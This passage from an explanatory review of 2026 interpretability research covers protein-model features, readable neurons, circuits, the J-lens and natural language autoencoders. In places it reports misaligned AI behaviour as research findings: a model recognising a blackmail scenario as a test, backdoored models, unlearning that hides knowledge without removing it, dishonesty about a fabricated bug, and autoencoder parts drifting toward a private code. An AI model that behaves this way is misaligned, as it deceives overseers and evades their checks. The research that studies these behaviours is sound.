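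Some studies compare features with laboratory data. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* looks at mutations that change one amino acid. Proteins had lost more function in experiments when the mutation switched off a feature for something like a binding site at more positions. The researchers hadn't trained the dictionary on those experiments, so the agreement is good evidence that the features track something real. But the experiments measured the damage directly, and the features only help explain it.

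*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a test against ordinary statistics. The team classified 974 microbial enzymes into 161 types, using the 64 strongest of 16,384 features from ESMC, a newer protein model.

| Method | Correct type |
|---|---|
| Counting which runs of three amino acids occur | 57.3% |
| Which features are active | 78.9% |
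| BLASTp, which searches for similar known proteins | 80.5% |
| Which features are active, and how strongly | 85.6% |

BLASTp found no similar protein for 123 of the enzymes, which count as errors in its score. It was right about 92% of the time on the rest, so the standard tool is hard to beat when a known relative exists. The features are more useful when there isn't one. For the 123 enzymes without a match, the classifier's top five guesses included the right type 62.1% of the time. In a harder test, the researchers left an entire type out of training and asked only for its broad class. The classifier was right 47.7% of the time using the features and 26.6% using the runs of amino acids.

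This comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on ESMC's raw activations. In language models, such classifiers often did better than dictionary features. The study also lists 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes. These came from a keyword search of an existing database, not from the features, and their functions remain untested.

A retest of a feature from the genome model Evo 2 shows why that missing comparison matters. The model's developers had reported that the feature fires on prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tried the feature on new genomes and found that it worked cleanly on some and was noisy on others. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the feature scored 0.636 on average. An ordinary classifier trained on the same model, which is a simpler tool, again did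 better, scoring 0.680. The feature's score is respectable for a single feature, but prophages were already a known concept.

### Candidates for a new finding

The non-profit Biohub (2026) released ESMC and the ESM Atlas, which uses the model to organise 6.8 billion protein sequences. Biohub also designed new proteins to bind to targets in cancer and immunology, and laboratory tests confirmed that many of them work. Those designs came from ESMFold2, a model that predicts proteins' shapes, so they are evidence of what protein models can do but not of what feature dictionaries can do.

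Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that the Atlas groups Fanzor proteins, which cut DNA in organisms such as fungi, with the bacterial protein TnpB, although their sequences have little in common. Biologists had already linked the two, so this is another rediscovery, but a difficult one. New gene-editing tools based on such groups are still a possibility, not a result.

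Another example is TMEM65, a protein linked to mitochondrial disease whose function was long unknown. In Benchling's *Behind the Model*, Biohub's Sal Candido says that the Atlas showed similarities between TMEM65 and proteins that carry ions across membranes. Separate experiments found that TMEM65 exchanges sodium for calcium. This fits the Atlas result, but Candido doesn't say that the Atlas prompted the experiments. A fair test of discovery would require publishing the prediction before anyone did the laboratory work.

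Candido also reports that AI agents predict a protein's function well from descriptions of its active features, though he gives no figures. This result mixes two sources of knowledge, because ESMC learned only from sequences, but GPT-5, which wrote the descriptions, was trained on a great deal of biology. One could test what the features add by giving the same agents the sequence and the results of a standard search instead, and checking whether they predict function as well.

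Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* comes closest to a new finding about the world. It is about Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and Goodfire wanted to know how a classifier based on Pleiades was able to detect Alzheimer's disease from these fragments.

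Earlier research had pointed to methylation, a type of chemical mark. Probes showed that Pleiades represents both methylation and the length of each fragment, but they didn't show which one the classifier relied on. Goodfire then trained a dictionary on the model's last layer and traced the classifier's decisions back to the dictionary's features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

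This led to a hypothesis that Goodfire could test without Pleiades. Goodfire computed seven simple measures of fragment length for each of 354 regions of the genome, then used a selection procedure to reduce the 2,478 results to 11. It trained a logistic regression on those 11 using data from 81 people and tested it on 25 people from another study.

| Information used | Score on the 25 people (0.5 is guessing) | 95% confidence interval |
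|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals are so wide that fragment length might not be better than methylation. Goodfire acknowledges that the sample is small and that fragment length could reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Age is another possible explanation. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* measured blood samples from 1,446 people and found that the sizes of DNA fragments change with age. This is less of a concern in Goodfire's training group, where patients and healthy people were well matched for age.

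Ordinary statistics could have produced the same result. Fragment length is easy to measure, cancer researchers already use it, and the final classifier is a logistic regression that anyone could have run on the same samples. The dictionary gave Goodfire a reason to try fragment length when it had expected methylation to matter most. Goodfire calls this "hypothesis triage", which is more modest than discovering a fact about Alzheimer's disease. Studies of larger groups, which Goodfire says are under way, are needed to determine whether the link between fragment length and the disease holds.

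## Can neurons be read directly, without a dictionary?

Researchers turned to feature dictionaries because a model's neurons seemed too hard to interpret directly. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues could not make sense of the typical neuron in their small model, and an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata, who started that project, now thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Goodfire published in October 2026, argues that most neurons are understandable as they are. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and much of the essay's evidence is informal, but several 2026 studies with more systematic evidence also support it.

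### The famous tangled neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron belongs to an image model and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers also found that almost no neuron was easy to interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model many of them studied in the field's early years. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network that has too few neurons for its concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same ones.

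Cammarata instead blames InceptionV1's design, which overloaded its later layers, and weak tools that made the neurons look even worse. In a version with the same size and training data, but with newer design changes that help deep layers learn, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car. If superposition were the cause, each neuron in the small versions should have combined unrelated concepts.

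Another standard example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature fed into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

These findings weaken the original case for superposition, but they come from image models. For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B. These audits treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles mainly do one thing, though many have minor offshoots into related subjects. About 7% combine two related jobs, and the other 2 to 4% are still unexplained.

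Watching a neuron develop during training makes many of its offshoots easier to understand. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also came to respond to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Even with this history, a person who sees the neuron fire still has to work out which of its triggers was present.

The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job and which activations are weak enough to ignore. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata therefore treats the figure as a rough guide. Counting poles rather than neurons also raises it, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one at each pole, counts as two clean poles. The design of newer neurons is a good reason to count this way.

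### Gated neurons

A traditional neuron gets the number n, which multiplies its output vector w, from a single weighted sum. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums, g and u, and combine them. In the common version called SwiGLU,

n = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g × σ(g).

Probes use the same function σ to turn a score into a probability. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to 1, so SiLU(g) is close to g. When g is negative, SiLU(g) stays close to zero. The first sum therefore works as a gate that lets the second one through or blocks it.

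| g | u | SiLU(g) | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

With the gate open, the neuron can add a large multiple of w or of −w. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) works out which inputs do this. For n to be strongly positive, g and u must both be large and positive, so the input has to point along the sum of the two lists of weights. For n to be strongly negative, g must be positive and u negative, so the input has to point along their difference. These two directions are roughly perpendicular, so the poles respond to different patterns, and treating them as one makes the neuron seem more complicated than it is.

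### How many neurons does a prediction need?

If a model depended on thousands of weak activations at once, clear descriptions of the strong ones would explain little. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends on weak activations in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. When the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

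If the loss had been 2.0, this would lower a typical probability for the right token from 13.5% to 12.8%. Tigges and colleagues call the effect modest, but a small rise in loss with OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary corresponded to a large difference in training compute, so the same caution applies here.

The result also comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same 2.9% limit on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token across all layers rose about twentyfold.

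| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Someone who wants to explain a whole prediction has to deal with the absolute number, which reaches 286,000 even as the share falls.

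inneratom-ai also found reasons to doubt the original 7.8%. Goodfire's test left alone a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all of them compete in one ranking.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert processes only the tokens sent to it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

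### Predicting a neuron from its description

Even when only a few neurons are active, they may not be readable. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents investigate neurons and write a description of each, then tested the descriptions in three ways.

In the easiest test, a judge model used a neuron's description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text seldom resembles what a neuron detects, so even a vague description could do well. The label "fires on the word stop" would probably have passed, even though it was too broad for the feature Gao and colleagues described.

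The researchers next tested a neuron's effect on the model's predictions. They switched the neuron off, which made the predictions worse, and then substituted the activations that the judge predicted for each token from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This result is more convincing because it depends on the neuron's influence on the rest of the model as well as on the texts that activate it.

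Finally, a model used the descriptions to write new texts that made the neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would be unlikely if the descriptions were wrong.

The tests of neurons' effects and the tests on new texts mostly concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that these matter most because neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In those ranges, most neurons had only one kind of function, or one that far outweighed the others, but the researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

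Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested how easily a model can tell apart the texts that activate different units. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it sampled from the whole range. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) assume that each neuron mixes several meanings and sort its activations by meaning. Their descriptions matched the neurons' activity better than descriptions written in one pass.

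Neurons are also poor detectors of very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases from web text and looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each one. Both got high scores. But in the text that activated each detector most strongly, the transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.

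Even a good description may hold only for the kind of text used to write and test it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing the methods on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. Safety researchers most need explanations for unusual inputs like these. Such inputs have been hard to explain with dictionaries too. For example, error nodes hid how Haiku recognised a disguised request for malware. The post also suggests checking whether an explanation is more informative than reading the prompt.

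### Circuits made of neurons

Most attribution graphs use dictionary features because researchers assumed that a graph of neurons would be far too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using a simple grammatical task. For example, Llama 3.1 8B should continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do". Each prompt has a counterpart that needs the other form of the verb. The researchers measured m, the logit of the right form minus the logit of the wrong one.

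To rank the neurons, they multiplied the difference in a neuron's activation between the two prompts by an estimate of how much m changes per unit of activation. A neuron that has an activation of 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other, with an effect of 0.2 per unit, scores 0.4. The top-scoring neurons form the circuit. The researchers then replaced the activations of all other neurons with their averages and calculated

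faithfulness = (m for the circuit alone − m₀) / (m for the whole model − m₀),

where m₀ is the value when all the neurons are at their averages. If m is 4 for the whole model, 3.8 for the circuit and 0 for m₀, faithfulness is 0.95. In the reverse test, they replaced only the circuit's neurons with averages, which should bring the same ratio close to zero.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. These circuits were as small as those built from a public set of sparse autoencoders.

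Earlier comparisons underrated neurons because they treated each entry of a feed-forward layer's output as a unit. That output is in the coordinates of the residual stream, where no single entry is special. Circuits built from the neurons' activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those entries. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with the dictionary.

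The counts of a hundred and 286,000 neurons come from different tests. Arora and colleagues needed to preserve only the model's choice between two verbs, and they left the other neurons at their average values. The scaling study set the other neurons to zero and had to preserve nearly all of the model's predictive ability.

The researchers also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They traced the answer "Austin" to 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, including Texas and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of just one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer most of 50 similar questions with the state instead of its capital.

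This is good evidence that individual neurons can have a clear role in a multi-step computation. It does not explain the whole circuit, since the researchers chose the 23 by hand and left out the other 234. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The advantage of a neuron circuit over a dictionary circuit is that it uses the model's own neurons, so it has no reconstruction error and needs no extra training.

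Some dictionaries may be learning the neurons anyway. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and looked for features whose encoder row and direction both closely matched those of a single neuron. In late layers, these "neuron features" typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activations, although they were a small part of most dictionaries. They were much rarer in early layers.

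Neuron features were also more likely than others to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder with a different seed. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in another run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. In one with a million features, 22,000 had a close match and 10,500 of those were neuron features, so about half of the stable features came from something other than a single neuron. Still, a partial explanation for why some features are stable is that the model has a neuron for the transcoder to copy.

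Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons and transcoders as replacements for the feed-forward layer. For the neuron version, they kept only the strongest neurons and trained one matrix to correct the layer's output. This preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did, even though the transcoder reproduced the layer's output more accurately. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore has little effect on the model's predictions. However, at the sizes people normally use, attribution graphs built from neurons traced less of the model's behaviour than graphs built from Google DeepMind's public transcoders.

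### Looking at what a neuron adds

Most descriptions of neurons begin with the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead begin with the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. They interpret this vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to output.

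One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, though the prompts have little else in common. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a neuron as polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and changing it affects the model's behaviour on both. The "John" neuron would probably qualify. Its effect on the model can be called simple, but anyone using it to detect discussion of password cracking would get false positives from the Gospels.

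Shone and Dunlap also found that moving a neuron's output to another layer mostly preserved its meaning, so results from different layers are easier to compare than researchers had feared. Facts were spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether any of this is useful by selecting neurons for detecting harmful text and for steering. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activate each neuron most, its automated description and the words it promotes.

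The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods. These steering results look much better than those of dictionary features in AxBench, though the tests were different. One likely reason is that Shone and Dunlap considered what each neuron promotes when choosing neurons. Dictionary features also steer better when researchers choose them by their effects.

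Neurons can also help with audits, because a model keeps the same neurons when a developer fine-tunes it. An auditor can compare each neuron before and after fine-tuning, whereas a dictionary trained on the original model may no longer fit. Shone and Dunlap used such comparisons to find hidden behaviour in models deliberately given backdoors or other faults. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

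### Does this refute superposition?

Superposition could occur among a layer's neurons, in the residual stream, or in both. Nearly all the new evidence concerns the neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects directions to overlap in the stream but not among the neurons, because overlap in both would cause too much interference and the stream needs compression much more.

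Elhage and colleagues' count of neurons supports the distinction. By the middle of a deep model, far more neurons have added to the stream than the stream has dimensions. If most of those neurons stood for different concepts, their output vectors would have to overlap, so readable neurons would be evidence for superposition in the stream. This argument would fail if a great many neurons repeated the same few concepts, and nobody has counted the distinct concepts.

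Overlap in the stream would also make it hard to understand a network from its neurons alone. The connection between two neurons depends on a dot product, as it does between two transcoder features. When thousands of vectors share a small space, that product is rarely zero, even for unrelated neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights if they are useless or harmful to the model. They point out that the problem would remain even with a perfect set of features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections joined features that never fired together in millions of tokens.

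The evidence shows that neurons' strong activations are much more readable than most researchers believed in 2023, especially in later layers. The meaning of their weak activations is less clear, and some mixing remains even on Cammarata's account. Neurons also make up only the feed-forward half of each layer. Attention heads' additions to the stream don't pass through any neuron at that step, so reading a whole activation requires a method that works on the stream itself.

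## What do methods that turn activations into words add?

The simplest way to read the residual stream is to treat an unfinished activation as if it were the final one. Normally a model multiplies only the vector from its last layer by the unembedding, the matrix that gives every token a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation h from an earlier layer:

softmax(W_U · norm(h)).

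Here W_U is the unembedding, norm is the rescaling the model applies before the unembedding, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of h.

The logit lens needs no training and works well in late layers, where the residual stream is close to its final form. Earlier layers may use different directions for the same concept. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic gave a model a prompt whose answer, "red", required first identifying Mars. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but in lower layers it gave fragments such as "vah".

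The Jacobian lens (J-lens), a correction published in July 2026, measures how directions in each layer affect the words the model eventually outputs.

### Averaging over many contexts

Suppose someone adds a tiny vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The later layers pass the change on, so the final vector at position t, or at any later position t′, changes by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ.

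The part in brackets is a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is how much entry i of the final vector changes per unit of change in entry j of the activation. The J-lens uses the average of these matrices over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t.

This gives one fixed matrix per layer. The readout is then

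lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Averaging separates what an activation could lead the model to say from what the activation does in one context. For example, pushing along a hypothetical direction for basketball would raise the score of "ten" in a prompt that asks how many letters the sport's name has. Few prompts ask that, so the effect on "ten" nearly disappears from the average, while the effect on "basketball" remains because it recurs wherever the conversation might turn to the sport. Including later positions also helps, because the model may not say the word until many tokens later. Even ten prompts were enough to beat the logit lens, perhaps because a prompt of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of positions to average over.

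One experiment distinguishes being able to say a word from being about to say it. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report any it noticed. They then added the J-lens vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. Claude named lightning at the point in its reply where it was supposed to report the thought, rather than writing about it straight away. Across 100 concepts, it reported the right one in most trials.

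An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a matrix to each layer, but trains it to predict the model's final output. On the Mars prompt, it showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the model, and "Mars" ranked too low to notice. A matrix trained this way can learn that the model tends to output "red" after activations about Mars. The J-lens has less room to anticipate later steps because it uses slopes, which describe tiny changes. Of the three methods compared, it is the worst at predicting the next token but the best at finding intermediate concepts, on all six sets of prompts.

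The J-lens also gives a more direct reading of the Tylenol message, because nobody had to specify danger in advance. Sofroniew and colleagues had to choose the "terrified" vector before they could measure it. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", well before the user asks for anything, the J-lens listed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when the dose was 8,000 mg, and "safely", "safe" and "maximum" when it was 1,000 mg. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

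### A dictionary with labels attached

The rows of the matrix W_U J_ℓ, called J-lens vectors, form a feature dictionary with one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Each direction is already labeled by its token, whereas people or models have to label a sparse autoencoder's directions after it learns them.

As with other dictionaries, a sum of a few entries can approximate an activation. A search procedure chooses which J-lens vectors to use and gives each a positive weight. The procedure must limit the number of vectors. A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so without a limit some combination could probably reproduce almost any activation. The researchers usually allow at most 25 vectors and call the set of possible sums the J-space.

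In the middle layers, a typical activation has about 25 J-lens vectors that contribute more than random directions would. Together they never account for more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explain. They represent far fewer than 25 separate ideas. For example, after the single word "shark", the readout included "whale", "fish" and "submarine". When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those words were present at any comma, even counting all the middle layers.

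The same matrix can help label features in other dictionaries. The top examples for one sparse autoencoder feature were technical passages on subjects such as neutron capture and the Hubble constant, which suggested a feature for scientific prose. But applying the J-lens to its direction gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature also fired on an artificial blackmail scenario. With the feature suppressed, the model called that scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

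### What the model uses these directions for

To test whether a component that covers less than a tenth of the activation matters, the researchers used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" vectors changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

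Swapping the middle concept worked about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" vector simply contains some of the direction for "8", because then both swaps should work in the same layers.

The researchers then built concept vectors without the J-lens, by averaging activations, and split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder. They tried each part in two tasks, the two-step questions and one where the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it.

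| What the researchers swapped | Two-step question: new answer ranked first | Naming an item: new item in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% | 88% |
| J-space part of the averaged vectors | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% | 0% |

The J-space part accounted for about 6 to 15% of these vectors' variance but most of their effect. The last row suggests that the rest works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

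Other tasks don't depend on this component. After Claude read a passage in Spanish, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". Claude then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and "Bonjour" when asked how to say hello in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

The result was even clearer for line breaks. An earlier study used a feature dictionary to find that Haiku keeps a detailed count of the characters on a line. In Sonnet 4.5, no numbers appeared in the J-lens while the model continued text and wrapped its lines. When a user asked for the line's length, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. A reader using only the J-lens would have missed the count whenever the model used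 it without being asked for it.

The broadest test removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position in a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero at the heaviest setting, while scores for sentiment, grammar and multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. Performance on translation, summarising and sonnet writing fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics fell much less when Claude could write out its working, as one would expect if writing takes over some of what the J-space otherwise holds.

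The study's name refers to a theory of human consciousness in which a small "workspace" shares information across the brain, but the researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

They also used the idea to design a form of training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. Its dishonesty score then fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test, run without interruptions, of whether it would admit to a fabricated software bug. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal left the version without this training at 0.25. On a second test of deception, the removal reversed only part of the improvement.

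### Where the lens reads poorly

In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts are mostly noise. The early layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or their directions may differ too much from the final layer's for an average slope to connect them. A test that didn't use the J-lens somewhat supports the first explanation. The researchers fed the model mixtures of two country names. In early layers the activations shifted gradually with the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the model they jumped from one country to the other.

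The vectors also match some concepts poorly, even in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped one concept for another in 16 kinds of question, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did.

The most obvious gap is concepts longer than one token. "Blackmail" shows up only as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. The researchers tried to fill this gap with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that lead up to the word, and the researchers averaged the activations just before the word would appear. They then subtracted the average for other words and corrected for directions along which activations vary a lot anyway. This lens showed "blackmail" as a whole word, but it sometimes skipped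 ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

The oracle lens, a version that needs more compute, uses a model trained to propose whole phrases. For the Tylenol overdose, it produced "this dosage be toxic and that's dangerous!", which has some of the grammar that a list of words lacks. For example, a J-lens readout can include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them.

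### Nanda's replication

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, contains responses from outside researchers whom Anthropic invited. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, worked with two junior researchers to repeat several experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts to build the lens.

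| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Intermediate words in multilingual prompts | Replicated, both for reading and for swapping |
| Prompts with typing errors | Replicated |
| Changing which item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping worked, but swapping the final answer always worked better |
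| Rhyme planning and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

If a model represents both France and Paris partly by a shared "Frenchness", swapping France may change the answer to a factual question without any second step. The Claude experiments ruled out this explanation, but the result for factual questions leaves it open. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and that a weaker model or a mistake by his team could explain the failures on poetry and arithmetic.

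Some single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary are Chinese phrases, such as "what does it mean", and these appeared in the lens after ambiguous sentences, including puns and lines of verse. Steering against these tokens made Qwen more likely to miss the joke in a pun. In one reply to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it earnestly discussed eggs as breakfast. The finding is preliminary, but it suggests that a lens can sometimes show what kind of processing a model is about to do.

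Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a shared "working memory" and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He is less sure of the more detailed claims about how this memory is structured. He expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, so he would use it to suggest explanations for strange behaviour, then test them with other methods.

### Natural language autoencoders

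A list of words is still a restricted description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of feature strengths inside an autoencoder with ordinary prose. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts. The verbaliser turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises

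L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where z is a description that the verbaliser writes for h, and R(z) is the reconstruction. All activations are first scaled to length one.

Both parts begin as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's vector. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one where h came from, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into the reconstruction. Training then has two stages:

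1. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and writes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This explains about 30 to 40% of the variance.
2. In the main stage, the verbaliser writes descriptions of new activations. Its reward is higher when the reconstruction error ‖h − R(z)‖² is smaller. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, with the original activations as its targets. The explained variance rises to between 60 and 80%.

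Choosing a word is a discrete step, so ordinary backpropagation can't carry the reconstruction error back through the text, and the verbaliser needs reinforcement learning instead. A further penalty keeps its writing close to how it wrote at the start of this training.

The loss doesn't reward text for being true or even readable. The two parts could develop a private code, and in some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers tested for a subtler code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the descriptions' ordinary meaning. Copying the whole input is impossible, because descriptions are shorter than 500 tokens and many of the activations come from longer texts.

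Researchers can also use the descriptions to steer the model. At the line break in the poem about a carrot and a rabbit, the description from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 included the word "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words. They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the activation. About half of the completions changed as intended. Some were odd, including one about a mouse in a house of a cat.

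### The reply in Russian

During testing, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied entirely in Russian.

The model's Russian reply did not seem to depend on the word "vodka". The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed it to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model eventually replied in and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

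This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from faint cues. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The NLA gave the researchers a reason to look for these examples, though it didn't find them. It's hard to imagine anyone training a probe for this in advance.

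### Knowing about a test without mentioning it

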